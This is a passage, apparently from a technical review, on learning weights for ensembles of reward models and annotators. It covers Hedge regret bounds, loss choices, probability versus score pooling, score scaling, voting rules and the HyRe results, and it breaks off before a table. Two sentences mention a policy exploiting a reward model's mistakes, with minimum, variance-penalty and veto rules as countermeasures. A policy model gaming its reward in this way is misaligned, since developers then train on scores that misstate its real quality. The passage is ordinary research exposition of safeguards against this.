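With log loss and $\eta = 1$, $e^{-\ell}$ is the probability given to the winner. It is linear in that probability, so the property holds exactly and the regret bound is $\ln N$. The regret itself equals $\ln(N w_b)$, where $w_b$ is the best source's final weight. In the example, A finished with 7/11 of the weight, so the regret was $\ln(3 \times 7/11) = 0.65$, below the bound of $\ln 3 = 1.10$.

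With squared loss, $e^{-\eta x^2}$ stops curving downwards once the error $x$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{2\eta}$. Errors can be as large as 1, so $\eta$ can be at most ½, which gives a bound of $2 \ln N$. Mourtada and Maillard note that squared loss allows higher learning rates if the system replaces the weighted average with a more complicated formula.

If the starting weights are unequal, the regret relative to a source with starting weight $\pi_i$ is at most $\ln(1/\pi_i)/\eta$. Suppose a developer gives one trusted reward model half the weight and splits the rest equally among 99 others. Under log loss, the bound relative to the trusted model falls from 4.61, its value with equal weights, to 0.69. The bound relative to each of the others rises to 5.29, so trusting the wrong model raises the bound by only 0.68.

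For losses between 0 and 1, *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives the standard regret bound, $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N/T}$. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019) point out in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* that no algorithm can improve on this order of growth in the worst case. With 0–1 error, the bound applies to the expected number of mistakes beyond the best source's, provided the system picks one source at random each round with probability proportional to its weight. A weighted majority vote has only a weaker guarantee of roughly twice the best source's mistakes.

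With 100 sources, the bounds are:

| Rule | Learning rate | Bound | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, log loss | 1 | $\ln N$ | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Exponential, squared loss | ½ | $2 \ln N$ | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Exponential, any loss from 0 to 1 | $\sqrt{8 \ln N/T}$ | $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ | 15.2 | 151.7 |
| Linear, squared loss | $\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{2 \ln N/T}$ | $3\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ | 45.5 | 455.2 |

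The first row is in different units from the others. Always answering 0.5 for 100 rounds gives a total log loss of 69.3 but a total squared loss of 25.

The last row's bound of 45.5 is weak, because a rule that ignored every source and always answered 0.5 would have a regret of at most 25 over the same 100 rounds. With 100 sources, the linear form's bound drops below this trivial rule's maximum regret only after about 330 rounds. One of Hao and Duan's fine-tuning experiments used five workers and 20 rounds, for which the bound is 12.0 and the trivial rule's regret is at most 5. The method may still work well in such a short run, but the theorem would not explain why.

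Much of the gap between the two forms' bounds comes from the proofs. At the linear form's rate of 0.20, the two forms produce nearly the same weights, but the exponential form with squared loss has a bound of 22.8, half the linear form's 45.5.

Cohen and colleagues use a bound that depends on how good the best source is. With their parameter $\beta = e^{-\eta}$, the combination's total loss is at most

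$$\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{1-\beta}\, L_b + \frac{\ln N}{1-\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, the setting used for web search, the bound is $1.39 L_b + 2 \ln N$. If one of 100 sources is perfect, the combination's total loss never exceeds about 9.2. If the best source makes errors, the bound is 39% more than that source's loss, plus the same 9.2, however long the run. Raising $\beta$ to 0.9 cuts the 39% to 5% but increases the second term to 46, so the bound is tighter only once the best source's total loss passes about 111.

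### What each loss rewards

A smaller bound doesn't make a loss the right choice, because the losses disagree about what counts as a good source. Suppose the first response has a 70% chance of being preferred. A source's expected loss depends on the probability it reports:

| Reported probability | Squared loss | Log loss | Absolute loss | 0–1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.220 | 0.632 | 0.460 | 0.300 |
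| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.420 | 0.300 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 1.389 | 0.304 | 0.300 |

Squared loss and log loss are lowest when the source reports the true probability, so they reward calibration. With 0–1 error, all four reports are equally good. Absolute loss rewards exaggeration, since the source does best by reporting 1. Cohen and colleagues' loss is of this kind. This did no harm in their experiment because their sources could only answer 0, ½ or 1, but it would favour overconfident reward models.

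Under log loss, the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. Suppose the first response in each pair has an 80% chance of winning, and one source always reports 0.8 while another always reports 0.65. The first source's average loss per pair is lower than the second's by 0.054 under log loss and 0.0225 under squared loss. If the first source then gives a winning response a probability of 0.001, it needs about 120 more pairs to make up the difference under log loss, but only 39 under squared loss. With a probability of 0.00001, it would need about 200 pairs under log loss and still 39 under squared loss.

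This sensitivity is useful if the probabilities can be taken literally, since giving a near-zero probability to the correct answer is then strong evidence against a source. But a Bradley–Terry model assigns the lower-scored response a probability of 0.001 whenever the score gap is 6.9, and an overconfident model can often produce gaps that large. Capping the probabilities limits the effect of these errors. With the 0.95 cap that Christiano and colleagues used, no winner gets a probability below 0.05, so the log loss never exceeds 3.

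Squared loss is the safer default for a mixed group of reward models and annotators. It rewards calibration, and because it is bounded, it needs no cap and limits the effect of any single pair. For annotators who only pick winners, 0–1 error works just as well. It is even more important that the loss reward honest probabilities when annotators can gain by misreporting.

### How quickly one source takes over

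Suppose that over 1,000 pairs one reward model makes 250 errors (75% accuracy) and another makes 270 (73%). With 0–1 error and $\eta = 1$, the first model's weight is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the second's, so the ensemble effectively uses only the first model.

The evidence for preferring that model is weak. If the two models err independently, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Two equally good models would show a gap this large about three times in ten.

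Other losses have the same problem. If each model always reports its own accuracy as its confidence, the expected ratio after 1,000 pairs is about $e^{21}$ to one with log loss and $\eta = 1$, and about 120 to one with squared loss and $\eta = 1/2$. The ratios are extreme because the update, like Bayes' rule, doesn't allow for two models being about equally good.

With a third model that is also right 73% of the time, again with independent errors, a plain majority vote is right 83% of the time, but the update is right only 75% of the time once it has settled on the best model. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) gives $\ln(p/(1-p))$ as the best weight for an independent vote from a source with accuracy $p$. The three models would get weights of 1.10, 0.99 and 0.99, so any two can outvote the third.

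These weights measure skill, so they settle as the accuracy estimates improve, whereas Hedge weights measure the evidence that one source is better than another, which keeps growing. Real reward models share many of their errors, so a vote would gain less than 8 points. Even so, two nearly equal sources should have nearly equal weights, but with a fixed learning rate Hedge eventually gives almost all the weight to one of them.

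### Slowing the takeover

The simplest remedy is a lower learning rate. The two weaker models can outvote the strongest after 1,000 pairs only if the strongest has less than twice the weight of each. With 0–1 error, this requires $\eta$ below 0.035. The standard tuning for the exponential form gives $\eta = 0.094$, which leaves the strongest model with 6.5 times the weight of each weaker one. Hao and Duan's formula, applied pair by pair, gives $\eta = 0.031$ and a ratio of 1.9, which is just low enough.

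The learning rate doesn't stay low enough to preserve a mixture of sources. After 10,000 pairs at the same accuracies, the gap is 200 errors, and the rate would have to be below 0.0035. The theorems' formula gives 0.0099, which makes the ratio of the weights 7.3. The theorems reduce the rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, but a lasting mixture needs it to fall in proportion to $1/T$, so that the weights depend on each source's average loss instead of its total. The drawback is that a bad source then keeps some of its weight forever.

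A developer who doesn't know how many rounds there will be can use the decreasing learning rate studied by Mourtada and Gaïffas, $2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$ at round $t$. It keeps regret below $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ for any stopping time $T$. If one source is better than all the others by an average of $\Delta$ per round, the weights concentrate on it after roughly $\ln N/\Delta^2$ rounds. With three models and a gap of 2 percentage points, that takes about 2,700 pairs. By then the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it is much more reasonable to commit to one model than it would be after the first few hundred pairs.

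They also prove that the regret in this easier case is at most $(4 \ln N + 25)/\Delta$, which does not depend on $T$. For the three models this bound is about 1,470, which is smaller than $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ only after about two million pairs. The result is more useful for showing when the weights concentrate than for predicting the loss.

### When the best source changes

Concentrated weights are also slow to recover. Suppose source A's log loss is 0.1 lower than B's on each of the first 500 pairs and 0.1 higher on each pair after that. A's cumulative loss is then 50 lower than B's after pair 500, and with $\eta = 1$, B catches up only at pair 1,000. By then the combination has lost about 50 more than a system that switched from A to B after pair 500.

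A floor on the weights, such as the one in Littlestone and Warmuth's variant, limits how far B's weight can fall behind A's. If B never drops below 1% of the total, it catches up with A in about 46 pairs. But a floor doesn't restore a useful mixture, because with three sources and a floor of 5%, the leader can still have 90% of the weight and decide nearly every pair alone.

Fixed share gets a similar effect more smoothly. After each update, the system takes a small fraction of the total weight and spreads it evenly over all the sources. If it redistributes 0.1% among three sources, each always has at least 0.033%, and B catches up in at most about 80 pairs.

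Mourtada and Maillard analyse a version that redistributes a fraction $1/t$ of the weight at round $t$, so it needs no tuning. They compare it with the best *sequence* of sources, and the regret grows with the number of switches. With log loss, three sources, one switch and 1,000 pairs, the bound is about 30, while the plain update loses 50 in the example.

They also allow new sources to join, which matters because developers keep releasing new reward models. If a model joins at round 1,000 under log loss, the regret relative to it from then until round 2,000 is at most about 9.

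Human annotators raise a related problem, since each judges only a few of the pairs. If the update skips absent annotators, an annotator who judges nothing keeps a weight of 1 while everyone else's shrinks. Mourtada and Maillard fix this by treating an absent source as if it had given the combination's own prediction. Under log loss, its share of the total weight then stays exactly the same until it returns. The guarantee for each source covers the pairs it judged.

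### The best source is not the best mixture

All of these bounds compare the combination with individual sources, or with sequences of them. Liu and Etesami call this a limitation, because a group can do better than any of its members.

Hazan includes an exercise, attributed to Claude Shannon, to find two stocks that each lose value exponentially, while the wealth of an investor who splits the money evenly between them after every round grows exponentially.

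The same thing can happen with preference pairs. Suppose source A gives the winner a probability of 0.9 on math pairs and 0.2 on all others, while source B does the reverse. Over 100 pairs, half of them math, each source has a total log loss of 85.7, which is higher than the 69.3 from always answering 0.5. Averaging the two sources with equal weights gives every winner 0.55, for a total loss of 59.8.

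The update with log loss and $\eta = 1$ has a total loss of 85.7, whatever order the pairs come in. Its joint probability for the outcomes is the average of the two sources' joint probabilities, which are equal, so its total loss equals each source's. It therefore has zero regret and meets its guarantee, but it does worse than both equal weights and a coin flip. Low regret is not evidence that learned weights do better than equal ones.

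Other algorithms do aim for the best mixture. For log loss, the problem is mathematically the same as Shannon's investment problem. Hazan describes methods whose regret is measured against the best fixed split of the money, which here means the best fixed set of weights. The first, by Cover, takes exponential time, but later ones based on Newton's method are much faster. Liu and Etesami instead look for the best committee of equally weighted sources. When errors are independent, that committee always consists of the few most accurate sources.

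### Wrong outcomes and unscored pairs

The guarantee takes the observed preferences as given. Hao and Duan consider outcomes that are wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, independently of what the sources reported. The average regret per round can then rise by up to $2\epsilon$, and more data doesn't reduce this increase. If 5% of the outcomes are wrong, the increase can be as large as 0.10, which is the difference in squared loss between a fairly good source (0.15) and one that always answers 0.5 (0.25).

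A regret bound also says nothing about pairs that nobody scored, yet those are usually the reason for learning the weights. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, prove a result for new pairs, provided that they come from the same distribution as the scored ones and that all the pairs are independent. With squared loss and a temperature of 4, which means $\eta = ¼$, the expected loss on a new pair exceeds that of the best source by at most

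$$\frac{4 \ln N}{n+1}$$

after $n$ scored pairs. With 100 sources and 1,000 pairs, the limit is 0.018.

If the temperature is too low, the update behaves much like picking whichever source has done best so far, and its expected loss falls towards the best source's more slowly than it could. The loss also falls more slowly in the worst case if the temperature keeps rising with the amount of data $T$, as with a learning rate proportional to $1/T$. A system that keeps a lasting mixture of sources therefore gives up the best possible guarantee relative to a single source.

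Even at the right temperature, the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of scored pairs. For any temperature, there are cases where the excess loss is well above the optimal rate with a probability that doesn't shrink as data accumulate. The guarantee also doesn't apply if new pairs come from a different distribution, as happens when training changes the policy that writes the responses.

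## How are weighted reward models combined into one reward?

The update gives each source a weight, which can multiply either the source's preference probabilities, as in Hao and Duan's system, or its scores, as in the method of Lee and colleagues. The same weights can lead to different winners depending on this choice.

### Averaging probabilities or scores

Suppose one reward model has a weight of 0.8 and scores the first response 1 point above the second. Another has a weight of 0.2 and scores the first response 5 points below the second. The weighted average of the score differences is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the second response wins. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the same differences into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.007 that the first response is preferred. Their weighted average is 0.59, so the first response wins.

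Averaging scores amounts to averaging log-odds. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the score difference gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{P}{1-P}$$

and the right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. The weighted average of the score differences therefore gives a combined preference probability $P$ with

$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = \sum_i w_i \ln \frac{P_i}{1-P_i}$$

In the example this $P$ is 0.45. Forecasting researchers call this method logarithmic pooling and the plain average of probabilities linear pooling. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes them as by far the two most studied ways of combining forecasts.

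Linear and logarithmic pooling differ most when a source gives a probability near 0 or 1. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one source gives an outcome a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling gives about 0.03, while linear pooling gives 0.25. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says logarithmic pooling takes experts seriously when they report low probabilities. That makes sense if they have good reasons for their confidence, but a reward model may just be overconfident. A source with a weight of 0.2 can move the combined probability by at most 0.2 under linear pooling, but logarithmic pooling has no such limit.

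Linear pooling tends to give probabilities that are too close to 0.5. If one source has good evidence for 0.9 and another has no information about the pair and reports 0.5, then with equal weights linear pooling gives 0.70 and logarithmic pooling gives 0.75. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites earlier proofs that linear pooling is not extreme enough on average, and a remedy that moves the pooled probability further from 0.5.

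The regret proofs for squared loss apply only to averaged probabilities, because squared loss is not convex in the score difference. Log loss is convex in the score difference, so averaging scores never gives a higher log loss than the weighted average of the sources' losses. But the proof of the $\ln N$ bound still doesn't apply to averaged scores, because it requires exp-concavity, which is stronger than convexity.

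*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) ran a forecasting system five times on each question and found that averaging the log-odds of the forecasts was not consistently better than averaging their probabilities. Averaging probabilities is safer for reward models whose confidence nobody has checked.

### Different scales

A 5-point gap between two responses' scores could mean that the reward model is very confident, or only that its scores are widely spread. Bradley–Terry training should fix the scale, so that a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. But overconfident models produce gaps that are too large, and models trained on ratings may use different units.

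If a developer doubled all of one reward model's scores, its 0–1 error would stay the same, but its influence on the average score would double. A weight learned from 0–1 error, which Lee and colleagues use for preferences, therefore controls only part of a model's influence. Their reward heads probably score on similar scales because they share a network and training data. Separately trained models lack that link, so their scales may differ more.

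*Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward between 0 and 1 with a much larger-scale reward based on the language model's own certainty. Adding the two before normalising made the certainty reward dominate the training signal by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy fell.

The usual remedy is to standardise each model's scores before combining them:

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of model $i$'s scores. *Two is better than one* and *DARC* (2026) compute them over the responses to the same prompt, while *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) computes them over the current training batch.

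For preference pairs, it matters a lot which responses are used to standardise the scores. If a prompt has only two responses, standardising within the prompt gives them +1 and −1 however far apart the scores were. The result shows which response each model scored higher, but loses how confident the model was. Taking one mean and one standard deviation per model from a large set of responses avoids this. Neither method makes the models equally reliable, since even a model that outputs random numbers has a standard deviation of 1 after standardising.

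Calibration uses labeled pairs to estimate how often the higher-scored response is preferred at a given score gap. The simplest version divides each model's score differences by a constant, chosen to give the lowest log loss on held-out pairs. Suppose that when the second model in the opening example scores two responses 5 points apart, the higher-scored one is preferred only 73% of the time. The constant is then about 5, and the model's difference of −5 becomes −1. Averaging the scores now gives a preference probability of 0.65 and averaging the probabilities gives 0.64, so most of the disagreement between the two methods came from the second model's scale.

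It makes sense to calibrate the reward models before learning their weights. Otherwise, squared loss or log loss will reduce a model's weight for overconfidence that could have been fixed by multiplying its scores by a single constant.

### Arbitrary offsets

Bradley–Terry training depends only on score differences, so adding any constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the training loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the median or minimum across several models meaningless.

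For example, suppose one model scores A at 2 and B at 1, while another scores A at 0 and B at 3. The lowest scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, so the minimum rule picks B. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its preferences, but the lowest scores become 2 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks A. The plain average puts B ahead by 1 point in both cases.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the offset during training by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of each pair's scores. This pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero.

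Offsets do little harm when the combined reward is a weighted average. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the best policy under the training objectives it studies. Rescaling the rewards does change the best policy, because it alters the balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Standardising within each prompt also alters this balance, since it divides the rewards by a different number for each prompt.

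Offsets also matter when responses to different prompts compete, as when a developer uses scores to select training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, kept the top-scoring 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts. They then adjusted each score by subtracting the reward model's average score for other responses to the same prompt, and selected again. The adjustment left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Responses selected by the original scores had averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection, so the adjustment lost some of the gain over random selection. The offsets evidently contain useful information even though the training objective does not constrain them.

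### Limiting extreme scores

Another way to limit the effect of extreme scores is to pass each one through a logistic function. For a single response this requires a reference point, because the arbitrary offset would otherwise change the result. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare each response with a reference response and use the reward

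$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \ln \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, its score is an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's own responses.

Each term is the log probability that the response beats the reference on one property. If the judgements are independent, the sum is the log probability that the response beats the reference on every property.

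In their example, one response has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Adding the raw scores gives an exact tie, because the second response's high score makes up for its low one. The transformed reward ranks responses by the product of their chances, which is 0.81 for the first and about 0.45 for the second, so it favours the balanced response. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) similarly criticises adding up rewards, because the sum can hide a critically low score behind several slightly positive ones.

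This formula is meant for models that measure different properties. If five models estimate the same preference, they will give low scores to many of the same responses, and the sum counts each shared low score five times. Multiplying each term by a learned weight, with the weights summing to 1, would avoid the repeated counting and still penalise low scores.

### When averaged probabilities form a cycle

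Averaged scores always put the responses in a consistent order, because each response ends up with one number. Averaged probabilities may not. Suppose three equally weighted sources rank three responses as follows:

| Source | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three sources prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each source reports a probability of 0 or 1, the average probability for each of these preferences is 0.67. No single set of scores can reproduce these averages, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

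Less confident sources produce weaker cycles. If each source gives its best, middle and worst responses 2, 1 and 0 points and converts the differences with the Bradley–Terry formula, the averaged preference probabilities in the cycle are only 0.53. Unequal weights can also remove a cycle. If the sources give only 0 or 1, a source with more than half the weight determines the result for every pair, and its ranking has no cycles. Cycles should therefore become rarer as the learned weights concentrate on fewer sources.

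Training on averaged probabilities has the same problem, because a policy trained with DPO still implies a score for each response. For the cycle above, the best fit gives all three responses equal scores, so the policy learns nothing from the three pairs, even though each showed a two-to-one preference.

### Finding the best order

To produce a ranking, a system has to break the cycles. Cohen and colleagues measure how well an order agrees with the combined preferences by adding up, over all pairs, the preference for the item placed higher. In the three-response cycle, an order can match at most two of the three majorities, so the highest possible agreement is 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 5/3.

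Finding the best order is provably NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This holds even if each source only sorts the items into three levels. With two levels, such as good and bad, the problem is easy because ranking the items by the total weight of the sources that rate them good gives the best order.

The proposed greedy method for the general case scores each item by adding up the combined preferences for it over the other items and subtracting the preferences against it. It ranks the item with the highest score first, removes that item, updates the remaining scores and repeats.

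The greedy order always reaches at least half the best possible agreement, and in some cases only slightly more. This guarantee is weak because the better of a random order and its reverse also reaches half. The method did much better in tests. An improved version first separates the groups of items whose preferences form cycles, then orders the items within each group. On random preferences among up to nine items, it came within about 5% of the best order.

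The hardness result matters little for a typical prompt, because a computer can check every possible order of the responses. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine responses at once, which have 362,880 possible orders. The result matters more for long lists such as search results.

Turning the combined preferences into a final order can also add to the loss. The regret bound covers only the combined preferences. Cohen and colleagues show that the final order's loss can be higher by up to its total disagreement with those preferences, divided by the number of feedback pairs.

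### Which voting rules work with learned weights

Some systems need only a winner, which they can choose with a voting rule. In *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning*, Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia (2017) study whether a system with a fixed voting rule can bring its average loss close to the best voter's by changing only the voters' weights. In each round, the voters rank a set of options, and each option then turns out to have a loss between 0 and 1.

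Majority rule shows why this is hard, because a tiny change in the weights can have the largest possible effect on the loss. If voters with 50.1% of the weight support the better of two options, the loss might be 0, but it jumps to 1 if their share drops to 49.9%.

The answer depends on whether the weights, the voting rule or both involve chance:

| Weights | Voting rule | Can average regret go to zero? |
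|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | Yes |
| Set by past performance alone | Any reasonable rule without chance, such as majority | No |
| Set by past performance alone | Lottery based on points for each rank, such as randomised Borda | Yes |
| Set by past performance alone | Lottery that favours any option that beats all others head to head, such as randomised Copeland | No, with enough voters |

The random scheme in the first row follows a single source, picked with probability proportional to its weight. Hedge's guarantee under 0–1 error comes from this scheme. It works for any voting rule because it doesn't combine the votes.

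The second row extends the earlier result for rules that can only name a winner. An imaginary opponent who knows the weights splits the voters between two rankings that would elect different options, then gives a loss of 1 to whichever option wins and 0 to the rest. The system therefore has a loss of 1 in every round, while the best of the $n$ voters avoids the loss in at least $1/n$ of the rounds.

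In a points lottery, an option's chance of winning is a weighted average over the voters, so it changes smoothly with the weights and Hedge's guarantee still applies. Randomised Copeland counts the head-to-head majorities each option wins, so the chance again jumps when the weighted share of voters preferring one option to another crosses one half.

A lottery can meet the guarantee and still choose badly. Borda gives 2, 1 and 0 points to three options, so even if all voters agree on the ranking, randomised Borda picks their favourite only two-thirds of the time. This still meets the guarantee because the benchmark is the best voter's ranking put through the same lottery. A lottery based only on first places also meets the guarantee, and it always picks a unanimous favourite.

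For preference pairs, this is another reason to keep the averaged probability instead of turning it into a hard label. But the impossibility results assume a worst-case opponent who responds to the current weights, and ordinary preference data don't depend on those weights.

If the system learns only the loss of the winning option, the regret bound for the random scheme grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is ten for 100 voters. A deployed assistant gets only this feedback when it shows users just one response.

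### Accuracy weighting among the ensemble rules

Accuracy weighting is one of several ways to combine $N$ reward models. The others differ mainly in what decides each model's influence:

| Rule | Combined reward | What sets each model's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i$ | Nothing; all weights are equal |
| Accuracy weighting | $\sum_i w_i r_i$, with $w_i \propto e^{-\eta L_i}$ | Labeled preferences |
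| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | Disagreement |
| Mean minus variance | $\bar r - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$ | Disagreement |
| Parameter averaging | $r_{\bar\phi}$, with $\bar\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \phi_i$ | Nothing; all weights are equal |
| Prompt-dependent gating | $\sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i$ | The prompt, usually through a gate trained on labeled preferences |

$L_i$ is model $i$'s total loss on labeled pairs, $\phi_i$ is its parameters, and $g_i(x)$ is its weight for prompt $x$. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the variance penalty. *CSPF* (2026) applies the mean to normalised scores because its reward models were trained separately.

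*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* uses the minimum reward across models and a penalty on the variance of their rewards to stop a policy from exploiting one model's mistakes. These methods need no labels beyond those used to train the models, but they don't account for whether a model that disagrees with the others is usually right.

Suppose three reward models on a common scale score response A at 3, 3 and 0, and all score response B at 1.5. The mean ranks A higher, at 2 to 1.5. The minimum ranks B higher, and so does the variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$, which reduces A's score to 1. With accuracy weighting, the ranking depends on how accurate the third model has been. If the weights sum to 1, A scores 2.7 and ranks above B when the third model's weight is 0.1, but scores 0.6 and ranks below B when that weight is 0.8.

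The variance penalty is also sensitive to the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the developer has to choose $\lambda$ again. Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtract the standard deviation, which doubles along with the mean.

Parameter averaging merges several reward models into one network. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes reward models from one pre-trained model, varying the training settings and the order of the data, and then averages their parameters. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, whereas the other rules usually require running every model on every response. But the method works only if the models share their pre-training, so it can't combine models with different architectures, and it can't include human annotators. The average could be weighted by accuracy,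 but the developer would have to keep the separate models to continue measuring each one's accuracy.

Gating lets the weights depend on the prompt. A common form uses a small network that reads the prompt and outputs a number $a_i(x)$ for each model:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{a_i(x)}}{\sum_k e^{a_k(x)}}$$

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses standardised rewards, gating that depends on the prompt, and a veto intended to stop the image model from exploiting the rewards.

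A simpler form of gating runs a separate accuracy update for each category of prompt. In the earlier example of one source good at math and another good at everything else, separate weights for the two kinds of prompt would cut the update's total log loss from 85.7 to about 11.9. The system would have to recognise which prompts are math, and it could learn each set of weights only from that category's labeled pairs.

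## Do learned weights beat equal weights?

Averaged over a whole benchmark, learned weights have been more accurate than equal weights by under half a point to about five points, but in one comparison they were up to three points less accurate. Gains are most dependable when the sources differ widely in accuracy on the task and the labeled pairs come from that task.

### A hundred heads on one network

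The most thorough test comes from Lee and colleagues, whose method is called Hypothesis Reweighting (HyRe). They attached 100 small output heads to an existing reward model and trained them all on the same general preference dataset. Heads trained on the same data tend to become alike, so they gave each head a small, fixed random network and added its output to the head's score. During training, each head learns to compensate for its own random network, but on unfamiliar inputs the compensation is imperfect and the heads give different scores. Together, the 100 heads add only 0.03% to the parameters of a two-billion-parameter model.

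Given a few labeled pairs from a new task, HyRe counts each head's mistakes and sets the weights with Hedge, using 0–1 error and a learning rate of 1. After ten pairs, a head with one mistake has 20 times the weight of a head with four.

Lee and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, which is a collection of preference datasets covering chat, safety and reasoning. They learned separate weights for each dataset from labeled pairs in that dataset. The accuracies for three starting models were:

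| Weights | GRM-Gemma (2B) | GRM-Gemma2 (2B) | Skywork (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no added heads | 84.5 | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| Equal | 84.5 | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| Learned from 1 pair per dataset | 85.3 | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| Learned from 5 pairs per dataset | 86.4 | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| Learned from 10 pairs per dataset | 87.2 | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Best single head, chosen on the test data | 88.6 | 91.8 | 96.4 |
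| Best weights, chosen on the test data | 90.0 | 93.1 | 97.2 |

With ten pairs per dataset, learned weights beat equal ones by 2.7, 2.6 and 1.0 points. For GRM-Gemma2, half of that gain only recovered what the model had lost when the researchers added the heads. A single labeled pair made the same model slightly worse. The last two rows use the test answers, so they are upper limits that no real system should be expected to reach.

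Learned weights improved accuracy little, if at all, on the hardest chat comparisons. With ten pairs, switching from equal to learned weights raised GRM-Gemma2 from 73.1% to 74.7%, still below the original model's 77.2%, and lowered GRM-Gemma from 72.9% to 72.5%. Most of the improvement over equal weights was in safety and reasoning.

The 8B ensemble scored 95.0%, nearly matching the 95.1% of a 70B reward model. But the larger model was tested without adaptation to the individual datasets, so the fairer comparison is with the same heads under equal weights.

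The weights also helped to choose better text in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. On a dataset of summaries rated by people, equal weights won 61.4% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Weights learned from one labeled pair did worse than equal weights, at 60.0%, but weights learned from 16 pairs won 63.5%.

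HyRe's exponential update also outperformed other ways of setting the weights. In a separate comparison on the same kind of task, averaging the heads' scores equally gave 83.4% accuracy and a majority vote gave 83.7%, while HyRe reached 85.7% with five labeled pairs and 87.7% with 40. Using convex optimisation to find the weights gave only 84.5% with 40 pairs, although it reached 89.5% when given the test answers. Searching freely for the best mixture can overfit a small sample. Weighting heads by their confidence, which needs no labels, gave 68.4%.

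### Why ten pairs were enough

Ten pairs give a very imprecise estimate of a typical reward model's accuracy. If a source is right 75% of the time, the estimate has a standard error of about 14 points with ten pairs and 4 points with 100. Among 100 independent sources that are all right 75% of the time, about six would get all ten pairs right by luck.

HyRe's heads are far from typical, however. Within a dataset, the best head was on average 73 points more accurate than the worst, so the worst head's accuracy averaged at most 27%, far below chance. A few labels are enough to identify such a head, and much of HyRe's gain may come from removing bad heads rather than finding the best ones.

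To set weights, a system needs to know which sources are better, and two sources that judge the same pairs can only be told apart by the pairs on which they disagree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the pairs and their accuracies differ by $\Delta$, the measured gap after $n$ pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

For the true gap to be twice its standard error, the system needs roughly this many labeled pairs:

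| Share of pairs on which the sources disagree | 2-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 160 | 36 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 320 | 76 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 640 | 160 |

Nine pairs are enough for two heads that disagree on half the pairs and differ by 40 points in accuracy. Separately trained reward models are more likely to differ by a few points, which requires hundreds or thousands of pairs according to the table.

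A developer who can run every source cheaply could save labels by asking people only about pairs on which the sources disagree, but Lee and colleagues found only a small benefit. After 40 labels, accuracy was 88.8% with random pairs, 89.0% with pairs chosen by the heads' disagreement, and 89.8% with the pairs on which the weighted ensemble was least certain. With only one label, both methods did worse than random choice.

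### More heads, or better weights?

Adding heads can help more than weighting them. On ten RewardBench datasets, the accuracies were:

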